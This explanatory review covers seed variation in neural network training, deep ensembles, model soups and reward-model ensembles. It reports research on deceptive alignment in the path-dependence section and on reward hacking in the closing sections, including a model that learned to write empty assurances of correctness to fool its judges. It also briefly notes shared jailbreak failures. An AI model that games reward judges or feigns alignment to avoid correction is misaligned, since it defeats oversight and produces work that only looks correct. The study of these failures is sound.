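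van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated the whole pretraining of language models. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. The seed set both the starting weights and the way the program shuffled and packed the text. Within each size, accuracy on multiple-choice questions followed nearly the same course in almost every run. So did measures of how well the models' internal activations encoded grammar and meaning. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers. Both were models of the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in loss and unusually low final accuracy.

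But models with similar accuracy often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa between seeds settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means the models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Kappa was higher early in training, at about 0.7, perhaps because all the models at first chose the same wrong answers.

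McCoy and colleagues suspected that their BERT models would have varied even more if each had been pretrained separately. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 safety-trained models and found that the inputs on which two models' refusals failed correlated at 0.984 when the models shared a pretraining run, 0.811 when they shared only the data recipe, and 0.779 when they shared neither.

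### Certified robustness

Seeds can also affect how well a network withstands small changes to its input, even when ordinary accuracy is nearly the same. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small classifiers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They stopped each run once its accuracy reached 99.4%, and the standard deviation of the final accuracies was 0.057 points.

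Le and Cao then ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change below a given size can alter a network's classification of a particular image. They tested 100 images and defined certified robustness as the percentage for which the proof succeeds. The best and worst MNIST seeds differed by up to 83 percentage points. Le and Cao repeated the experiment with ten networks that look for frost in photographs of Mars. They also tested whether seeds that did well on some images did well on others, by splitting the 100 images into halves and correlating the networks' scores on the two halves.

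| Images | Largest change allowed | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 98.9% |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 98.6% |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 96.6% |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 83.4% |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 31.1% |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 73.3% |

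The MNIST differences are real, since a seed that did well on one half of the images almost always did well on the other. But their size depends partly on how much change Le and Cao allowed. The mean score falls from 81.6% to 22.3% as the allowed change rises from 0.006 to 0.008. Near such a steep drop, two networks that tolerate slightly different amounts of change can have very different scores. A failed proof is also weaker evidence that a network isn't robust than a successful attack is. The verifier had five minutes per image, so some networks may have scored badly because they were hard to analyse.

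The Mars results are harder to interpret. With a mean of 62% on 50 images, sampling error could be as large as 7 points, more than the standard deviation between seeds. The low correlation of 31.1% may therefore reflect the small number of images as much as any real change in which seeds were best.

Le and Cao also looked at 11 papers that reported improvements in certified robustness. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, well below the standard deviation of Le and Cao's MNIST networks, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals. The papers' methods were designed to improve certified robustness, and their results may vary less between seeds than those of Le and Cao's ordinary training, but we can't tell without repeated runs.

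### How a stable average can hide unstable behaviour

Correlated errors limit an average over test inputs just as they limit an average over models. Suppose a test has n inputs, a model with a random seed gets each one right with probability p, and success on any two inputs has correlation r across seeds. The variance of accuracy between seeds is

p(1 − p) · [r + (1 − r)/n]

In Jordan's fully trained networks, r, the correlation between errors on different examples, was close to zero on ordinary images, so with thousands of images the variance in accuracy between seeds almost vanished. But on the swapped sentences in HANS, the mean accuracy was 19% and the standard deviation between seeds was 17 points. If r had been zero, a test of 1,000 such sentences would have given a standard deviation of only 1.2 points. To get 17 points, r must be about 0.19. A model that takes more account of word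 order will do better on many of these sentences at once, so the errors on different sentences don't cancel out.

This difference barely affects MNLI scores if few MNLI examples depend on word order. If 1% do, a model that gets 66% of these right instead of none gains only 0.66 points overall, about half the range across McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs. The training loss also changes little, so training only weakly favors the better rule. Similarly, living nerve circuits that differ can behave alike until conditions change.

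This reasoning also explains the stable results in HANS. Runs don't vary on unfamiliar inputs if they all learn the same rule for them, right or wrong. But the reasoning doesn't identify what differs inside the networks, and Jordan says the reason for the extra variation on shifted image sets is unknown.

### High and low path dependence

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have a related concern about behaviour that tests don't reveal. One example is deceptive alignment, in which a model with different goals behaves well during training so that its developers won't change it. These researchers call training path-dependent if small changes in how it proceeds can greatly change the finished model's behaviour. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger considers high and low path dependence separately, because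 researchers know too little about which solutions training favours. He concludes that training would favour deception in both cases.

If training is highly path dependent, what a model learns early shapes what it learns later. Tests halfway through training are then informative about the finished model, and an early correction may last. But two laboratories that follow nearly the same recipe may get models with different goals, so evidence that one is safe is only weak evidence that the other is. Predicting the outcome also requires knowing the order in which the model learns things, not just which solution is simplest overall.

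With low path dependence, nearly every run ends with the same kind of solution. Researchers can study one model carefully and apply what they learn to the others, and small differences between laboratories matter less. However, later training may replace what an early test examined or undo early corrections. If the usual solution is bad, retraining with a new seed won't help. Developers would have to change something that affects all the runs, such as the data or the objective.

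The experiments suggest that path dependence varies from one behaviour to another, which would make this division too simple. The seed had little effect on BERT's MNLI accuracy or its failure on passive sentences, but a large effect on how it handled sentences with swapped subjects and objects. In PolyPythias, the seed had little effect on overall accuracy but more on individual answers. A model that otherwise behaves normally may also keep traces of its run's starting point. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites work in which language models kept a fingerprint of their training seed.

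Stable pretraining across seeds is weak evidence that reinforcement learning will be stable too. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own outputs, so an accidental habit in its early outputs can become part of its later training data and grow stronger. Pretraining on a fixed collection of text has no such feedback loop.

Comparing seeds also tests only one kind of path dependence. Almost every random start might lead to the same result, even if a brief, deliberate change early in training would lead to a different one. If an outcome occurs in one random run in a million, 100 runs will almost certainly miss it, but it could still be easy to steer training towards that outcome on purpose.

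Early differences don't always allow a useful prediction either. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the way the weights changed during training, and found that the two outliers left the normal course long before their scores fell. But they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably, and stopping a bad run that late would save little.

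### Releasing one model or combining several

A developer who trains once and releases the result takes whatever behaviour that seed produced. Training several times and keeping the model with the best validation score may not help, as was the case with the speech models. Variation between seeds can also mainly affect one group of users. Ginjala and colleagues tested their models on Fair-Speech, a set of recordings labelled by speaker group. Black speakers had the highest error rate, and it varied by 4.68 points between seeds. The usual confidence interval, calculated by resampling the recordings for a single model, was only 1.76 points wide because it leaves out variation between training runs.

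The same omission can mislead researchers who compare training methods. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that its researchers had treated any difference between two recipes as an effect of the recipes. When they reran one recipe with new seeds, the variation from training was roughly twice as large as the error bars they would usually have quoted. Some of the differences they had reported were too small to distinguish from chance.

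Variation helps a developer who has a good test for the behaviour that varies. The average BERT model got 19% of the swapped sentences right and the best got 66.2%, so using a test like HANS to choose among the 100 could have greatly improved accuracy. The developer would still need to check the chosen model on fresh examples, in case its score on the first set was luck.

Combining several models can help even when no one knows which is best. But a majority vote would not have fixed BERT's low accuracy on the swapped sentences. The vote is right only on sentences that at least half of the models get right, and because the models averaged 19% accuracy, these can be at most 0.19/0.5, or 38%, of the sentences. The best single model did much better than that.

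Disagreement between runs can still be a sign that the training data left an answer open. Agreement is less reassuring, since all the BERT models failed on nearly all the passive sentences. Even on ordinary MNLI examples, the models were either all right or all wrong on 7,052, and they were all wrong on 526 of these, or 7.5%. McCoy and colleagues note that some of the 526 arguably had incorrect labels, but others required counting or world knowledge that none of the models had learned to apply.

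## Averaging independently trained networks

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained copies of a network. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still treat it as the gold standard for estimating how much to trust a network's predictions. But an ensemble is also a much bigger model than any of its members, so its success may come more from its size than from its diversity.

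### How a deep ensemble works

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the standard recipe. A developer chooses one architecture and trains it about five times on the whole training set, each time with a new seed. The runs don't interact, so they can take place at the same time on different machines. For a new input x, each network gives a probability to every possible answer y, and the developer averages these probabilities over the M networks:

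p(y | x) = (1/M) · Σ p_m(y | x)

Averaging the networks' probabilities can give a different answer from a majority vote. Suppose two networks each give "cat" a probability of 45% and "dog" 55%, while a third gives "cat" 95%. A vote would choose "dog", but the average probability of "cat" is 62%, because the confident network outweighs the two unsure ones.

Older ensemble methods often train each member on a different random sample of the data, a technique called bagging. Drawing N examples with replacement from a set of N leaves out about 37% of the set. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse. Neural networks usually do better with more data, and the random starts already made the members differ enough.

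On ImageNet, one network misclassified 22.2% of the test images. Averaging five networks lowered the error rate to 19.1%, and averaging ten lowered it to 18.7%. These rates are close to 18.3% + 3.9%/M, where M is the number of networks, which has the same form as the variance formula for correlated errors. If the pattern continued, five networks would give about four-fifths of the improvement that an unlimited number would.

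Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a network's confidence drops when it should. They trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters, for which no answer could be right. As they added networks to the ensemble, it spread its probabilities more evenly over the ten digits. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with dropout left on and averages the results, still gave confident answers for some letters. The ensemble's members agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1.

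### Results under distribution shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared ensembles of ten networks with other ways of estimating uncertainty. They measured accuracy and calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. They distorted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each.

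Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortion grew. The ensembles were the most accurate on distorted images and the best calibrated under strong distortion. They were also best at sorting newsgroup posts by topic when some posts came from unfamiliar topics. They predicted clicks on advertisements best at most levels of shift, but dropout gave better probabilities when Ovadia and colleagues scrambled more than 60% of the categorical data. On CIFAR-10, results kept improving as ensembles grew to as many as 50 networks, though five gave most of the benefit.

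Temperature scaling also reduces overconfidence and requires less computation than averaging networks. It uses validation data to find one number that makes all of a network's probabilities more or less extreme. It worked well on ordinary test images, but calibration got worse as the images became more distorted. The validation data contained no distorted images, so they gave no information about how much to lower confidence on such images.

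Ovadia and colleagues also tested whether ensembles performed better simply because they had more weights. They trained single CIFAR-10 networks with twice as many filters, the units that detect patterns in an image. Under medium and strong distortion, these networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals.

### Why separate runs are worth averaging

Many Bayesian methods also average the predictions of several networks, but they draw the networks from a learned distribution over the weights around a single solution. These methods have a stronger theoretical basis than deep ensembles but usually do worse in practice, especially under distribution shift. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, proposed that these methods usually explore only one mode, meaning one good solution and its close variants, while separate random starts lead to different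 modes. They compared networks by their predictions as well as their weights, because networks with different weights can compute the same function. Their experiments supported the explanation.

Averaging networks that make different predictions does not always give better predictions. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) offer a theory of when it does. They assume that the data have a "multi-view" structure, in which several features can each identify most members of a class. Once a network has learned one of these features, it labels most training examples correctly, so training puts little pressure on it to learn the others. A network from another run may happen to learn a different feature, so the ensemble can use more features than any single member.

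A simplified example shows how large the benefit can be. Suppose ears and whiskers each distinguish cats from dogs. Both are visible in 80% of photographs, only the ears in 10%, and only the whiskers in 10%. Each run learns one of the two features at random, and the resulting network assigns each animal a probability of 50% when that feature is hidden. A single network therefore has to guess on 10% of photographs and gets half of those wrong, for an error rate of 5%. When five networks are averaged, one that learned the visible feature is enough to determine the answer, because those that learned the other feature give both animals equal probability. The ensemble has to guess only if all five runs learned the same feature, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16, so the expected error rate falls from 5% to about 0.3%.

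The benefit of averaging disappears if every run learns the same feature, as may have happened with the BERT models that all failed on passive sentences. It also shrinks if networks are confidently wrong, rather than unsure, when the feature they rely on is missing.

This account depends on training the networks independently. According to Kim and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li also trained ten networks together to reduce the error of their combined output, but the combination was barely better than one network. Kim and colleagues found the same with language models, where training ten together lowered the loss by only 0.02. Joint training corrects the members only for mistakes that the whole group makes, so once one member has learned a useful feature, the others gain less from learning a different one.

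The theory also explains how distillation can give one network most of an ensemble's advantage. In distillation, a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher", here the ensemble. A training label identifies a photograph only as a cat. The ensemble's probabilities also reflect how much the animal resembles a dog or a fox, which depends on features that different members learned. To match these probabilities, the student has to learn more features than the labels alone would require. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that this works for data with the multi-view structure. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) describes the idea that real data have this structure as a hypothesis, mainly about image classification.

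### The larger-network objection

An ensemble of five networks has five times as many weights as one network, so comparing it with one of its own members favours the ensemble. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) instead compared ensembles with single networks that did equally well on ordinary data.

One experiment compared an ensemble that averaged four copies of ResNet-18 with a single wider network, WideResNet-18-4. The measure was the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. Both scored about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer and harder set of test images collected in the same way. The ensemble and the wider network also improved on a single ResNet-18 for mostly the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on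 CIFAR-10.1, about as high as one would expect between two ensembles of equal performance.

Abe and colleagues then examined robustness across many architectures. When researchers plot networks' accuracy on shifted images against their accuracy on ordinary ones, the points usually fall close to a line. A network is "effectively robust" if it does better on shifted images than this line predicts from its accuracy on ordinary ones. The lines fitted to ensembles and to single networks were nearly the same, with coefficients that differed by at most 1%. Ensembles that mixed different architectures did no better. Averaging improved accuracy on shifted images, but only by as much as the improvement on ordinary images would predict.

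Abe and colleagues also questioned whether disagreement among members is a useful warning of unfamiliar inputs. One measure of the uncertainty in a set of probabilities is U(p) = 1 − Σ pᵢ², which is zero when one answer has all the probability. For an ensemble, it splits exactly into two parts:

U(average prediction) = average U of the members + variance of their predictions

If one network gives two answers probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 50% each, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. Their mean prediction, 70% and 30%, has an uncertainty of 0.42. The difference of 0.08 comes from the networks' disagreement.

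In a comparison by Abe and colleagues, disagreement among ensemble members added little evidence of a shift beyond what the members' own uncertainty already gave. Members disagree more on shifted images than on ordinary ones, but their disagreement was almost the same on ordinary and shifted images about which the individual members were equally unsure.

These results can be reconciled with those of Ovadia and colleagues, whose wider networks did not help under strong distortion, because the two studies used different tests. Ovadia and colleagues widened a network by a fixed amount and looked for an improvement, whereas Abe and colleagues chose a larger network that matched the ensemble on ordinary images and then tested it on shifted ones. A larger network may be just as robust as an ensemble when it is equally accurate, but making a network larger doesn't guarantee that accuracy. Abe and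 colleagues acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble can be difficult, and they recommend ensembles as a simple and dependable way to improve performance. Apart from practical convenience, though, they see no reason to prefer an ensemble over an equally good single network.

### Language models with limited data

The objection is weaker if no larger network matches the ensemble. Kim and colleagues found such a case by training language models on only 200 million tokens of web text, which could be repeated during training. Larger models overfitted until Kim and colleagues raised the weight decay to as much as 30 times its usual value. Loss then fell steadily as model size increased. They fitted a curve to estimate where the loss would level off, and made similar estimates for ensembles.

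The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token. Raising e to the power of the loss gives a more intuitive number. For example, a loss of 3.43 corresponds to choosing among about 31 equally likely tokens.

| What grows without limit | Estimated limiting loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a single model | 3.43 | 31 |
| Number of models with 300 million weights each | 3.34 | 28 |
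| The same, with settings tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 | 26 |
| Both the number of models and their size | 3.17 | 24 |

An actual ensemble of three 300-million-weight models already did better than the estimated limit for single models. But the members had to be large enough. Ensembles of 150-million-weight models levelled off above 3.43, no matter how many members they had.

The improvement from 3.34 to 3.27 came from choosing training settings for the ensemble as a whole. Members worked best together with about twice as many passes through the data and half as much weight decay as a single model needed. Each member then overfitted more, but averaging cancels some of the errors that overfitting adds. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) tested this idea on image, graph, table and text classification. Using the ensemble's validation score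 to decide when to stop training and how to adjust confidence generally worked as well as or better than tuning each member separately, but the benefit varied widely between tasks.

Varying either the data order or the starting weights is enough to get most of the benefit, and data order helped slightly more in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Fredsgaard and Schmidt, citing Fort and colleagues, describe starting weights as the main source of diversity and data order as a smaller one. Which matters more may depend on the kind of network or the amount of training.

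Kim and colleagues also distilled eight models into one. The ensemble members generated new text, and a student with 300 million weights trained on nine parts generated text to one part real text. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size and 3.32 for the ensemble. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement while needing an eighth of the computation to run.

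This result supports part of the larger-network objection. The student did better than the estimated limit for ordinary single models of any size, so a small network can represent most of what the ensemble learned. Ordinary training on 200 million tokens didn't find suitable weights. Diversity helped produce better training material, and the finished model didn't need to contain eight separate networks.

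One teacher was enough for some improvement. When a 300-million-weight model generated text for a new student of the same size, the student trained on both real and generated text and reached a loss of about 3.43. Allen-Zhu and Li's theory treats this as a hidden form of ensembling, in which the student combines the teacher's features with others it learns because of its own random start. The student needed the real text to improve. In a separate comparison, a student trained only on generated text had a loss of 4.07, worse than its teacher's 3.71.

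The limiting losses are extrapolations from models with at most 1.4 billion weights, and Kim and colleagues advise readers to treat them as rough estimates. Repeating the single-model estimate with three seeds changed it by no more than 0.02, much less than the gap between single models and ensembles. The estimated advantage of ensembles also persisted when they increased the data to 1.6 billion tokens. They measured loss on held-out text from the same source as the training data and scores on standard question-answering tests, but did not test whether ensembles are more robust to distribution shift than single models with the same loss.

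### When the members are too similar

Averaging has been less successful for diffusion models, which generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. At each step, a network estimates how to change the image to make it more realistic. In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) averaged these estimates across separately trained networks. The estimates became slightly more accurate, but the images did not consistently improve on CIFAR-10 or on a collection of face photographs. In one test on faces, the ensemble did better than its average member but worse than its best.

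One possible reason is that the training loss is a poor measure of image quality, so lowering it slightly makes no visible difference. Another is that the ensemble members were too similar to each other. Razafindralambo and colleagues cite earlier work in which diffusion models with different starting weights, or even different architectures, converged to similar functions and produced similar images from the same initial noise.

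Ensemble designs that save memory can reduce diversity among the members. BatchEnsemble stores one shared grid of weights for each layer and gives each member its own multiplier for every row and column, so members can differ only in how they scale the rows and columns. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, four separate networks would need four million numbers, while BatchEnsemble needs 1,008,000.

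*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compares BatchEnsemble with other methods on CIFAR-10 and on severely corrupted versions of the images. In the table below, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and disagreement would be zero if all members gave identical probabilities.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Calibration error, corrupted images | Disagreement, corrupted images |
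|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 55.8% | 32.3 points | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 57.8% | 25.1 points | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 57.5% | 20.6 points | 0.176 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 54.7% | 30.8 points | 0.008 |

BatchEnsemble performed much like a single network. In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, its members had nearly identical weights and predictions. The researchers who introduced BatchEnsemble reported better results using larger networks and longer training than Zamyatin and colleagues did, so its members might differ more at a larger scale.

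The deep ensemble's main advantage on corrupted images was in calibration. It was only 1.7 points more accurate than the single network, but its calibration error was about a third lower. At 20.6 points, that error was still large, so a user who relied on the ensemble's confidence would often be misled. Some methods that take less compute use a single network and measure how far an input lies from the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg give some of these methods top ratings for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

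Members that differ on ordinary data can also start to fail together after a shift. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, point out that a plain average then passes on the shared errors instead of cancelling them. Their method weights members unequally and looks for the combination whose loss rises most slowly as class proportions move away from those in the reference data. On several text-classification tasks, it outperformed other methods designed for distribution shift. Reweighting can only help, though, if some members still do well after the shift.

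### Averaging weights instead of outputs

Developers can avoid running every network in an ensemble by averaging the networks' weights into a single network, which researchers call a model soup. For networks with weights w₁ to w_K, the soup has weights (w₁ + … + w_K)/K.

This usually fails for networks with different random starts, because they can store the same computation in different places. Consider a network with two weights, a and b, that computes

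f(x) = max(0, a·x) + max(0, b·x)

The network outputs the absolute value of x when a = 1 and b = −1. Another training run might learn a = −1 and b = 1, which gives the same outputs. Averaging the outputs of the two networks also gives the absolute value of x, but averaging their weights sets both a and b to zero, so the resulting network outputs zero for every x.

Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights are much easier to combine. Their units start with the same roles, and fine-tuning changes the weights relatively little. Write each network's weights as w₀ + d_k, where w₀ is the shared starting point and d_k is the change made by training, and let d̄ be the average change. If the changes are small enough for the output f to respond to them almost linearly, then

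(1/K) · Σ f(w₀ + d_k) ≈ f(w₀ + d̄)

The left side is the output of an ensemble and the right side is the output of a soup, so the soup gives nearly the same predictions using only the compute needed to run one network.

Kim and colleagues found that soups of two and four separately pretrained language models averaged about 35% on three multiple-choice tests. Random guessing would get about a third of the answers right, and a single 300-million-weight model got 58%. The researchers then took Llama 3.2, Meta's pretrained model with three billion weights, and trained eight copies further on four billion tokens of mathematical text. One copy averaged 35.8% on three maths tests, an ensemble of all eight averaged 40.6%, and a soup of the eight averaged 41.3%. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens of the same collection averaged 39.2%.

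Kim and colleagues explain the contrast using loss basins, which are regions of weight space where the loss is low. Separate pretraining runs end in different basins, and the average of their weights may fall between them, where the loss is higher. Copies that share a starting point can stay in the same basin, where their average also has a low loss.

The mathematical results show that ensemble members can be similar enough for weight averaging and still differ in useful ways. But Chang, Kuo and colleagues' safety-trained models failed on largely the same inputs when they came from the same pretraining run, so combining the weights or outputs of such models would probably leave most of those failures in place.

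## Using several reward models against reward hacking

Reinforcement learning is a harder test for an ensemble than the experiments described so far, because it trains a language model to produce whatever outputs score highest. In the earlier experiments, nobody chose the test inputs to exploit the ensemble's mistakes. Several research groups have used ensembles to do the scoring, hoping that when one member scores an output too high, the others will give it low scores.

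### How a reward model guides training

People can't rate every output that a language model produces during training, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their preferences. Raters compare two responses, A and B, to the same prompt. The reward model gives each response a score, r, and training adjusts its weights so that this formula predicts the raters' choices:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_A − r_B))

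If B scores two points higher than A, for example, the predicted chance that a rater prefers B is 88%.

Developers can use the scores in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, a training program changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. It usually subtracts from each score a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting values.

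Both methods favour responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose 100 responses are equally good, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the highest score will be about 2.5 points too high, compared with 1.5 points for the best of ten responses. Reinforcement learning adds another problem by moving the language model towards kinds of response that were not in the reward model's training data. The score keeps rising, but real quality often improves for a while and then falls, which is a form of reward hacking called overoptimisation.

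### Ways of combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores r₁ to r_k of k reward models:

Mean: R = (1/k) · Σ r_i

Minimum: R = the lowest r_i

Penalised mean: R = mean − λ · (1/k) · Σ (r_i − mean)²

The last formula subtracts λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets how much disagreement counts. The table below applies all three formulas, with λ = 0.5, to an honest summary and two summaries that use tricks to raise their scores.

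| Response | True quality | Three models' scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest summary | 6 | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Trick that fools one model | 3 | 15, 3, 3 | 7 | 3 | −9 |
| Trick that fools all three | 3 | 8, 9, 10 | 9 | 8 | 8.7 |

The model that gave the first trick 15 points scored it ten points above the honest summary. Taking the mean cuts this lead to one point, so the trick still wins. If that model had given the trick 11 points, the trick's mean score would have been 5.7 and the honest summary would have won. The minimum and the penalised mean both put the first trick well below the honest summary. But all three formulas rank the second trick above the honest summary. The models' scores for the second trick vary no more than their scores for the honest summary, so the penalty doesn't help.

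Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to be comparable. The preference formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a reward model could add 100 to both without changing its predictions. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solved this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

### Early success with fine-tuning seeds

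Coste and colleagues followed a design by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human raters, so researchers can measure true quality cheaply. The gold model, which had seven billion weights, labelled pairs of responses, and smaller reward models learned its preferences from those labels. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. Each ensemble had five reward models that shared pretrained weights and training data but used different fine-tuning seeds.

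In best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final gold score over that of the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. There was no overoptimisation when the ensemble used the minimum or the penalised mean of the models' scores, but there was when it used the plain mean and the labels were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the penalised mean reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. When training used noisy labels and the plain mean, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold, a sign that the language model was exploiting individual reward models. When the mean was penalised for disagreement, the variance grew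 by only about 20%.

Reversing labels at random may have favoured ensembles, because the reversals follow no pattern and the errors they cause may differ between training runs. Human raters share habits, such as favouring longer answers, and every reward model can learn these from the same data.

### Pretraining seeds and shared errors

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks. They also varied the pretraining seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. They then fine-tuned each copy with five seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

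The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary validation data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But in best-of-n sampling they often gave different outputs the highest score, another case of underspecification. Given 64 summaries of a Reddit post, two of the largest models ranked the same summary first 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% if they didn't.

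The next table compares single models with five-member ensembles that use the mean score. The win rate is how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the original language model.

| Weights per reward model | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
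| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

Varying the pretraining seed roughly doubled the benefit of an ensemble, or more. But as with deep ensembles, a single larger network can do about as well. Five models with 770 million weights each, or 3.85 billion in total, did about as well as one model with 3 billion. Five of the smallest models did worse than one of the middle size. How the scores were combined mattered less than it had for Coste and colleagues. With the largest models and different pretraining seeds, the mean did best and the minimum did worst, at 88.3%.

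Under reinforcement learning, the ensembles delayed overoptimisation but did not prevent it. Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant using their smallest reward models and measured its quality with the larger one. When they halved the weight of the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025, quality fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with an ensemble of different fine-tuning seeds, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with an ensemble of different pretraining seeds. Ensembles of larger reward models with different pretraining seeds showed no such decline on this measure. However, evaluation by a separate language model, not trained on the same preference data, showed more reward hacking than evaluation by the larger reward model.

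All the members also rewarded some of the same tricks. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant responses in the preference data were lists, but after reinforcement learning with the ensemble, about half of the assistant's responses were. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original posts. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers. Changing the pretraining seed made little difference on that task, probably because every reward model favoured the same simple strategy of writing less.

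Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles of reward models are useful for flagging borderline cases but are overconfident far from their training data. If the models have all learned that a somewhat longer summary is usually better, they may all give very high scores to an extremely long one.

### Cheaper ensembles and WARM

To save computation, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three output layers on one shared network. This design performed about as well as three complete reward models.

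In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) averaged the weights of several reward models to make a model soup. The models shared their pretraining but differed in data order, in settings such as the learning rate, and in some cases in which checkpoint of an earlier fine-tuning run they started from. A language model trained with an average of six reward models beat one trained with the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. A larger language model, which had also supplied the preference labels, judged these comparisons. Averaging ten models delayed the decline in quality but didn't raise the peak.

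Ramé and colleagues offer a simplified theory of how averaging weights differs from averaging scores. If a run learns to use some feature with probability p, that feature counts for p in a large ensemble and p² in WARM, which averages the networks' weights. A feature that one run in five learns therefore counts for 0.2 in the ensemble and 0.04 in WARM, while one that every run learns counts fully in both. Reducing the influence of rare features helps when they come from memorising mistaken labels, and WARM did memorise fewer of these labels. But it does not protect against a bias that all the runs share, and Ramé and colleagues warn that WARM would probably keep a preference for length if all its members had one. WARM also produces only one score, so there is no disagreement between scores to penalise.

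### Judges from different model families

Instead of training a dedicated reward model, some developers now prompt a general language model to judge whether an answer is correct. They can combine judges from different companies, which should differ more than copies of one model trained with different random seeds. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that this still isn't enough to prevent reward hacking.

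Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, on school maths problems. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that a judge answered "Yes" when asked if the solution was correct. When the model judged its own work, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but collapsed after much longer training. The model had learned to write empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four judges: the model itself and one each from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising.

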